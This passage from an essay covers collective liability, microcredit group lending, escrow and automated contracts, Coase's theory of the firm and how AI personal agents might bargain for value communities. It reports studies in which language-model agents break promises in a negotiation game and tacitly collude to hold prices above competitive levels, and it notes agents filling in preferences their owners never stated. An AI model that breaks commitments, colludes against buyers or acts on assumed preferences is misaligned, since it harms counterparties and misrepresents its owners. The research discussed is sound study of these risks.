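Collective liability was in decline by the late thirteenth century in the places Greif studied. Merchant communities had become larger, more numerous and more diverse, probably in part because of the trade that the system encouraged, and these changes weakened it. In a larger town, people knew less about their neighbours' honesty. With more towns to trade with, a city could replace a partner it fell out with, so the threat to stop trading lost force. Diversity reduced political support for the system at home, presumably because careful merchants resented losing their goods over a reckless neighbour's debts. In an earlier paper, *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions* (1997), Greif also points to movement between communities as a cause of the decline.

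Territorial courts that held individuals liable gradually replaced collective liability, but only where governments were strong enough to run them. In 1326 the French king concluded that putting royal officials in charge of justice at the Champagne fairs had reduced trade, and he restored collective liability there.

A worldwide religion or environmental movement is far larger and more diverse than any medieval town, so it would probably police its members badly as a single body. Its congregations or local branches might do better if each were responsible for its own members.

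### Leaving a group to punish its own

In their 1996 article *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked why neighbouring ethnic groups usually live in peace. They compared two ways of keeping the peace. In the first, if someone from one group cheats a member of another, the victim's whole group stops cooperating with the cheat's whole group, which responds in kind. Fear of such a feud discourages cheating, but a single misunderstanding can start one. In the second, the victim's group keeps cooperating and leaves the cheat's own group to punish the cheat. Members of that group usually know who was responsible, whereas an outsider may not.

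Medieval cities combined the two, since the threat of a trade stoppage gave Pisa its reason to punish the defaulter. Policing within a group is less likely to cause a feud, but it works only if the group punishes its own members. If a strict Preserver sabotages a Settler village, the other strict Preservers may secretly approve.

In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson explains why it can make sense to punish a group even when some of its members are innocent. The members may be better placed than any outsider to find and control the guilty person, and the punishment gives them a reason to do it. Employers are liable for their employees' mistakes partly for this reason.

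This argument makes collective punishment easier to defend when the group can pass the penalty on to the culprit, as Pisa did. It is much harder to defend when members have no power over one another. The two moderate Preservers might be punished for sabotage they opposed and couldn't prevent.

A congregation that is liable for all its members' conduct has reason to watch them closely and turn away newcomers it doesn't trust. It may also make leaving difficult, since it can't control former members. Outsiders who hold the whole group liable because enforcement is easier that way may therefore weaken the right to leave, which protects dissenters.

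### Loans that borrowers guarantee for each other

Experiments with small loans have tested collective liability directly. Many lenders to the poor have followed the example of the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh and required borrowers in small groups to repay the loan of any member who defaults. In theory, members then choose reliable partners, watch how they spend the money and press them to repay.

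Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, ran two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. The first covered 169 existing lending centres on the island of Leyte. At randomly chosen centres, the bank announced that members no longer had to cover one another's debts. No group objected, and the researchers often saw members clap. After three years, default was no higher than at the other centres. The results rule out a rise of more than about two percentage points in the share of loans not fully repaid 30 days after they were due.

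Those borrowers had already chosen one another under joint liability, so the second trial tested whether that mattered. The bank was considering 124 villages and randomly assigned each to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only. It eventually opened centres in 68 of them. Repayment again didn't differ across the three. But loan officers were less likely to succeed in setting up a group under individual liability, reportedly because some were unwilling to lend without guarantors.

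Members of the converted centres on Leyte did monitor one another less. Default rose among those who had weak social ties beforehand, but not overall. All the centres kept their weekly meetings, where members repaid in front of one another, so concern for reputation may have replaced some of the pressure.

Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011), in *Group lending or individual lending?*, also removed the meetings. They studied 1,148 women in 40 Mongolian villages. A bank offered joint-liability loans in 15 villages, individual loans in another 15, and neither in ten. The two kinds of loan had similar rates of default, defined as paying an instalment at least 90 days late.

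The Mongolian borrowers had put up security. About 91 percent of the individual loans had collateral, worth on average almost 90 percent of the loan, and groups had to save a fifth of the sum they wanted to borrow. Collateral may have taken the place of neighbours in getting borrowers to repay.

Women in villages with group loans became about 10 percentage points more likely to own a business than women in villages without loans, and their households ate more and better food. Individual loans had no clear effect on business ownership or diet. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that group discipline kept women from passing the money on to friends and relatives. In the Philippines, by contrast, the switch to individual liability helped the bank attract and keep more clients.

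Two natural experiments found that joint liability improves repayment. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Cole, Zia and colleagues, 2012) found that when an Indian lender switched from individual to group liability, the same borrowers became 11 percent less likely to miss a monthly instalment. *Repaying Microcredit Loans* (Mahmud, 2019) found a significant improvement after a similar switch in Pakistan, possibly because members already knew one another. These lenders didn't choose at random who would switch, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. The Indian study also counted missed instalments, which are much less serious than default, so joint liability may make people pay more punctually without changing whether they repay in the end.

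Borrowers also repay because they want another loan. Two communities that divide distant galaxies only once have no future deal to protect, so they would need some other reason to keep their promises.

### Holding each person to the deal

AI agents could back many small promises with deposits held in escrow. To deter cheating, the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating.

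Suppose someone could gain $100 a year by breaking a deal, an inspection costs $10, and tying up money costs 5 percent a year. If the inspector checks everyone, a deposit of just over $100 is enough, and the yearly cost per person is about $15. If the inspector checks one person in ten at random, the deposit has to be $1,000 and the cost rises to $51. If the inspector checks one in a hundred, the deposit rises to $10,000 and the cost to about $500. Checking fewer people saves money on inspections but requires deposits that many people couldn't afford. A Pisan merchant in Florence needed no deposit of his own because his compatriots' goods served as one.

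An *automated contract* is a program that makes a payment or transfer when certain conditions occur. The parties cannot back out, but the program can act only on information it receives. It can confirm a bank transfer by itself, but checking whether a valley is still wild requires a camera or an inspector, and someone can tamper with the camera or bribe the inspector.

Proofs of an agent's instructions could show that the agent will carry out its side of a bargain, but a Settler whose agent is provably honest can still break the bargain by hiring a builder.

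ARIA's Scaling Trust programme aims to make tools of this kind practical. In the thesis behind it, Obadia counts enforcing agreements among the costs that AI is "collapsing", and imagines agents that can verify things cheaply in both the digital and the physical world. Verification is likely to be harder in the physical world, for the same reason as with the valley.

### AI agents that write their own contracts

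Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether binding contracts help AI agents cooperate. In their game, CT-Bench, two copies of the same language model try to cross a board of red and blue squares. A player uses up a chip of the same colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips for the green start and goal squares. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip. On many boards, at least one player can't reach the goal without the other's chips.

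In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises. Six models from 2025 failed to keep 32 percent of them on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small model Qwen-3-30B. Some of the failures may have been accidents, because a player who had run out of chips couldn't pay.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one type of contract, a separate model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. In another type, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model decided before each move whether the agreement covered it.

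| Boards on which each player needs the other | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. On average, neither they nor coded contracts covered quite enough squares for both players to finish, so players still had to trade during the game. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many trades as those with coded ones, and often refused trades, saying they already had a contract.

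Coded contracts helped the weaker side most. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, the dependent player's score rose by 68 percent, while the independent player's didn't change significantly. The type of contract also mattered. When players bargained over shares of their final points instead of over squares, only one of them was promised anything on 39 percent of these boards.

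The models were not the strongest of their time, and newer ones may break fewer promises. Each model played only against itself, and most played each board once per type of contract. The game also enforced coded contracts perfectly, which no real court or sensor does, and Wyse and colleagues warn that code may do worse when nobody can foresee every outcome. A promise to pay one red chip is easy to turn into code, but a promise to treat a valley as sacred is hard to code, and the congregation and the Settlers would still need somebody to interpret it.

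### What is left for collective liability?

Personal contracts could replace collective liability wherever a machine can check whether a promise is kept and a deposit can cover the harm if it is broken. If a landowner promises to leave a pond alone to protect a rare frog, a camera can monitor the pond and a small escrow deposit can cover any damage, so the neighbours don't have to be threatened with penalties.

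A group can still help people who have no deposit to offer by vouching for them. It can also share a member's losses from bad luck, whereas an escrow account takes the unlucky person's money. *Microcredit contracts, risk diversification and loan take-up*, by Attanasio, Augsburg and De Haas, shows that cautious borrowers may prefer joint liability because, when one member's project fails, the others' payments can keep everyone eligible for future loans.

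Where only the total is easy to measure, outsiders could check it every year and inspect individuals only when the total looks wrong. At the earlier prices, with a million members and one full inspection every twenty years, this would cost about $550,000 a year on average, compared with $10 million for inspecting everyone annually. But if the total is accurate only to within 1 percent, some 10,000 people could break the deal completely without anyone noticing. Tamper-proof records kept by personal agents would help, because an inspection could then uncover years of past cheating.

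Automated contracts may also weaken a community's own enforcement. Masten and Prüfer, in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, find that courts and communities tend to support different kinds of deals, but that having courts makes community enforcement less effective. One likely reason is that people fear expulsion less when they can still make enforceable deals with strangers. If automated contracts have the same effect, a congregation may find it harder to hold its members to promises that no program can check.

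Distance limits all of these tools. No inspector could reach a colony a million light-years away in time to matter, and by the time a report of cheating arrived, the colonists might not care about an escrow on Earth. The best time to check such a colony is before it leaves, when the other parties can still examine the instructions of the agents on board. After that, they would have to trust that the agents, and whoever lives with them, won't change those instructions on the way.

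## Do groups still have a job once everyone has a delegate?

A conservation movement finds people who care about the same valley, hires lawyers who know planning law, talks to the landowners and monitors them afterwards. A good personal agent could do all of this for its owner. The movement would then be an unnecessary middleman that charges dues and sometimes misreports what its members want.

An old theory of firms supports this prediction. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each transaction, while an employee signs one contract and then follows instructions within agreed limits. Organising work inside a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows and its managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally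 costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

Suppose a movement has hundreds of small jobs to do. The first costs $1 to organise among the members, the second $2, the third $3 and so on, while contracting any job to an outsider costs $50 in haggling and paperwork. The movement will organise 50 jobs itself. If AI agents cut the cost of an outside contract to $5, it will organise only five.

Coase pointed out in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, so firms shrink only if the cost of using the market falls further. If agents also make organising ten times cheaper, the jobs cost 10 cents, 20 cents and so on to organise, and the movement goes back to organising 50. If they make it twenty times cheaper, the movement organises 100. Agents that poll members and keep track of who has done what could plausibly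 have that effect.

Two of Coase's other observations favour groups. When people can't foresee what they will need, they agree on broad limits and give somebody authority to fill in the details later. Agents could instead sign a new contract every hour, but not with a colony a million light-years away, because messages would take too long. Coase also noted that a sales tax applies to market trades but not to the same transactions inside a firm, which encourages larger firms. Fees that platforms charge to stop agents from flooding them with offers would likewise encourage larger blocs.

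### What middlemen do besides searching

Spulber's *Market Microstructure and Intermediation* (1996) describes middlemen who set prices, hold inventory, give guarantees and monitor people on others' behalf. Spulber's book *Market Microstructure* goes further and explains the firm as a middleman between suppliers and customers. A land trust holds inventory in this sense when it buys a valley that comes up for sale and keeps it until supporters can raise the money, which a lone agent with its owner's $100 can't do.

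**Expertise** is probably the easiest of these jobs for agents to take over. Biglaiser's *Middlemen as Experts* (1993) showed that a middleman can make people better off when sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. Used-car dealers seem to fit the theory, since their cars are better than privately sold ones and cost more, especially when old. But a personal agent could learn to judge a car or a nature reserve as well as any expert.

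**Monitoring** is harder to hand over. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, explained banks as a way for many lenders to share one inspector. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives an example in which a business needs $1 million from 10,000 people with $100 each. Four times in five it ends up with $1.4 million, and otherwise with $1 million, but only its owner can see which. Lenders who can't check must threaten to shut the business down whenever it pays less than it promised, so one time in five they destroy it. If they could check, they would accept $1 million in a bad year, which would save $200,000 on average. But checking costs each lender $200, or $2 million in total.

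A bank can check once for $200. To give the lenders a reason to trust the bank, the banker promises them a fixed payment and loses the bank if it can't pay. With one loan, the bank would fail as often as the business. With two unrelated loans, it fails only if both go badly, which happens one time in 25, and with a great many it almost never fails. The business's interest rate falls from about 31 percent with no checking to 19 percent with a two-loan bank, and to about 6 percent with a very large one.

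If each lender had an agent that could do the check for 2 cents, all 10,000 checks would cost $200, and the lenders would no longer need a bank to keep the cost of checking down. But the business might not want to open its books to 10,000 strangers. And in a bad year, every lender would have to agree to accept less than the business had promised, so any one of them could refuse. Similarly, agents could watch a thousand valleys for a movement, but if a fire forces a landowner to break a promise, somebody still has to decide for everyone whether to forgive it.

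**Pooling risk** takes more people than any one agent represents. Suppose 10,000 pond owners promise to protect a frog, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of an accident that costs $10,000. An owner acting alone would need $10,000 in reserve. Together they can expect about 100 accidents a year and will very rarely have more than 130, so $130 each should be enough. Their agents could set up such a fund without a movement, though somebody would have to hold the money and check the claims. The fund also works only if the accidents are unrelated. A drought that dried up every pond would empty it, and Diamond's bank has the same weakness.

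**Certifying** needs an outsider, because an agent's word about its own owner is weak evidence. Shahidi and colleagues describe a system from the World Foundation that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person. This could replace a congregation's word that its members are real people, but not its word that they keep their promises. A trusted congregation's word can also hurt people it doesn't vouch for, since outsiders may assume that it turned them down.

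Reputation matters most for people who trade often, because a dealer who cheats loses years of future profit, while someone who sells one house in a lifetime loses little. The company that supplies a personal agent could act as a middleman by lending the agent its reputation, because it would lose customers everywhere if its agents cheated.

### What the internet did to middlemen

The internet made searching almost effortless. In the United States, the number of travel agents fell by nearly half between 2000 and the mid-2010s as people booked their own flights. Home buyers can now browse listings online too, but real estate agents still handle about 91 percent of American home sales.

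The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. A seat on a flight is the same whoever books it, but a house is expensive and hard to judge, and most people buy one only about once a decade. The industry's rules on commissions and listings may also have protected estate agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on early in markets like this, because they can draw on the experience of millions of transactions. Moral bargains over distant planets will be even rarer than house purchases, so people will want experienced help, but AI agents will have no record of past deals to learn from.

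Travellers moved to platforms such as Expedia and Airbnb instead of dealing directly with every hotel, and shoppers moved to Amazon. These platforms set the format of every listing, decide which ones appear first and take a fee. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet largely failed to make sellers charge the same price for the same thing, though many economists had expected it to. Retail, wholesale, finance, insurance and some related services grew from about 25 percent of American output in 1993 to 35 percent in 2025. Much of that growth may have nothing to do with the internet, but there is no sign in these figures that easier searching eliminates middlemen.

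Agents could repeat this pattern. In an open network, any agent could contact any other, as any browser can open any website. In a closed one, a company would supply the agents and let them deal only with others on its platform. When Meta launched basic agents for businesses in 2025, customers could reach them only through Meta's own services. People may have good reasons to choose a closed network, since its owner can remove fraudulent agents and insure users against mistakes. But the owner can also decide who bargains with whom. An open network needs many companies and governments to agree on standards, and it could still come to depend on one directory that sells its top listings.

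Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowed agents are convenient and work smoothly with the platform, but they may steer users towards whatever profits the platform. Platforms can also slow down or block other agents. If the Preservers all had to use one platform's agents, they could form a bloc only if the platform offered that option. An organised community could threaten to stay away until the platform let its members bring their own agents, a threat that would have little effect coming from one user.

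### A few models behind billions of agents

Even on an open network, billions of agents may run on models from a handful of companies. Shahidi and colleagues think the supply of agents could become as concentrated as that of models if successful agent providers have to build their own models. Krier also expects many agents to descend from "a few common foundational ancestors", but thinks companies and users will adapt them into a varied population.

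Researchers have tested how alike such agents are by checking whether they make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of ten agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so together they had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the usual formula, n agents with that correlation are equivalent to n / (1 + 0.68 × (n − 1)) independent ones, which stays below 1.5 however many agents are added. As a market, the ten agents were right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time.

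Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, whoever made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Better models are now available, and they may be even more alike if agreement rises with accuracy.

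Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to twenty firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms judged independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Similarly, if one model treats a small sect's proposals as strange, nearly every other community's agent may turn the sect down.

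Models can also settle on the same strategy without communicating. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language models set prices in a market for 200 rounds, where each could see recent prices but couldn't send messages. A seller who undercut three rivals charging the monopoly price could raise its profit for that round by about 70 percent. Even so, four copies of a Claude model captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, and four copies of a Gemini model captured 72 percent. DeepSeek's model captured 24 percent, and OpenAI's captured none because its prices drifted too high. Mixing models from different companies didn't reduce collusion on average, though markets with one model from each company were less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models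 may behave differently.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion broke down more easily among sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| Two, one patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less data about the other's prices | 7% |
| Two, running on models of different sizes | 21% |
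| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The frog lover who makes offers to four hundred landowners probably has little to fear from this kind of collusion. But someone who needs land from three particular owners might face the same high price from all three, even if they never agreed on it. Outsiders also benefit from weaknesses that agents share. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes what Affonso calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

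If owners have given their agents clear instructions, these shared models don't amount to a few group agents that nobody chose. In the forecasting study, agents instructed to bet against the truth made errors that were negatively correlated (−0.33) with those of honest agents on the same model. A Preserver and a Settler can therefore have agents that use the same model but bargain for opposite things.

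The danger is that agents will fill in preferences their owners never stated. Suppose people would split evenly over settling distant planets if they thought about it, but 80 percent never do, and the model behind their agents assumes that anyone who hasn't said otherwise wants the planets left wild. Then 90 percent of agents will bargain for wild planets. If an update reverses the assumption, 90 percent will bargain for settlement.

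On such questions, the model resembles a group agent, because it makes one judgement on behalf of millions of people. But those people can't vote on its instructions, and it doesn't give them the pooled funds or common front of a real bloc. Krier relies on users to leave bad providers, but switching helps little if rival models make the same assumption. Agents could ask their owners before taking a position, and Shahidi and colleagues stress that agents must learn when to do so. Communities could also work out their views in advance, give them to their members' agents, and test the models for assumptions that members reject.

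### Clubs, flash coalitions and layers

Groups can do many of these jobs without a single agent that bargains over everything, and Krier's mixed designs show several ways to arrange this.

A bargaining club combines only the owners' minimum prices. If the deal goes through, everyone receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that owners therefore do best by reporting their true minimums, because inflating a minimum can block the deal but can't increase that owner's payment.

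That is true if the buyer doesn't need every owner. Suppose five owners have minimum prices of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and a developer needs any four of their plots. The club can sell the four cheapest for $50,000 each, the minimum of the owner it leaves out. None of the four can raise that price by exaggerating their minimum, and one who claims a minimum above $50,000 loses the sale.

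If the developer needs all five plots, the lowest single price every owner will accept is still $50,000, but the most reluctant owner is now part of the deal and can raise the price by claiming $60,000. Even if everyone is honest, the developer has to pay $250,000 for land whose owners would have accepted $150,000 in total. A developer who values the land at $200,000 will walk away. Clubs therefore work best for people who own similar things, will accept money for them and can take one another's place.

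**A flash coalition** is a temporary alliance agents form to deal with one issue, as in Krier's example of the 10,000 residents who name a price for a factory's smoke. It suits a clear, urgent question on which the people affected want roughly the same thing. Since it may disband after the deal, it needs payment in advance or a self-enforcing contract, and it has no savings or reputation to offer as security. Agents that share a model may also form a coalition by mistake. If they all misread the same safety report, they could object on behalf of 10,000 residents within a second, and the factory might mistake one error for real public alarm.

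**Nested layers** limit what each agent may do, and Krier compares them to Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which forbids an agent to help with fraud whatever its owner wants. Next are the provider's terms, which may exclude topics that could harm its brand. The owner's wishes are at the centre. Krier notes that there could be other layers, and a value community could supply one. A congregation might require that its members' agents never offer a shrine for sale, but leave them free to bargain over everything else. Members would still bargain separately, which would avoid the joint-bargaining paradox, but no outsider could buy their consent to the shrine's sale one member at a time.

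This arrangement suits a community that agrees on a few firm limits and little else, provided that outsiders can verify those limits. But the congregation has no control over the layers outside its own. If a provider decided that bargaining over the ritual slaughter of animals was bad for its brand, every member who used its agents would lose representation on that subject at once. Krier would expect them to switch providers, but that would work only if another provider allowed the topic.

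**A standing community with a right to opt out** costs the most to run, but it is worth it when the work continues long after a deal, because somebody has to watch the valleys, hold the insurance fund, interpret old promises and protect the community's name. It also gives members a place to work out what they want before anyone bargains. The right to opt out suits decisions about members' own plots better than deals in which an outsider pays for everyone's consent.

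A flash coalition can also become a standing community in practice. If it had to re-form every year to deal with the same factory, its members would soon want a treasurer, a shared sensor and a rule for admitting newcomers.
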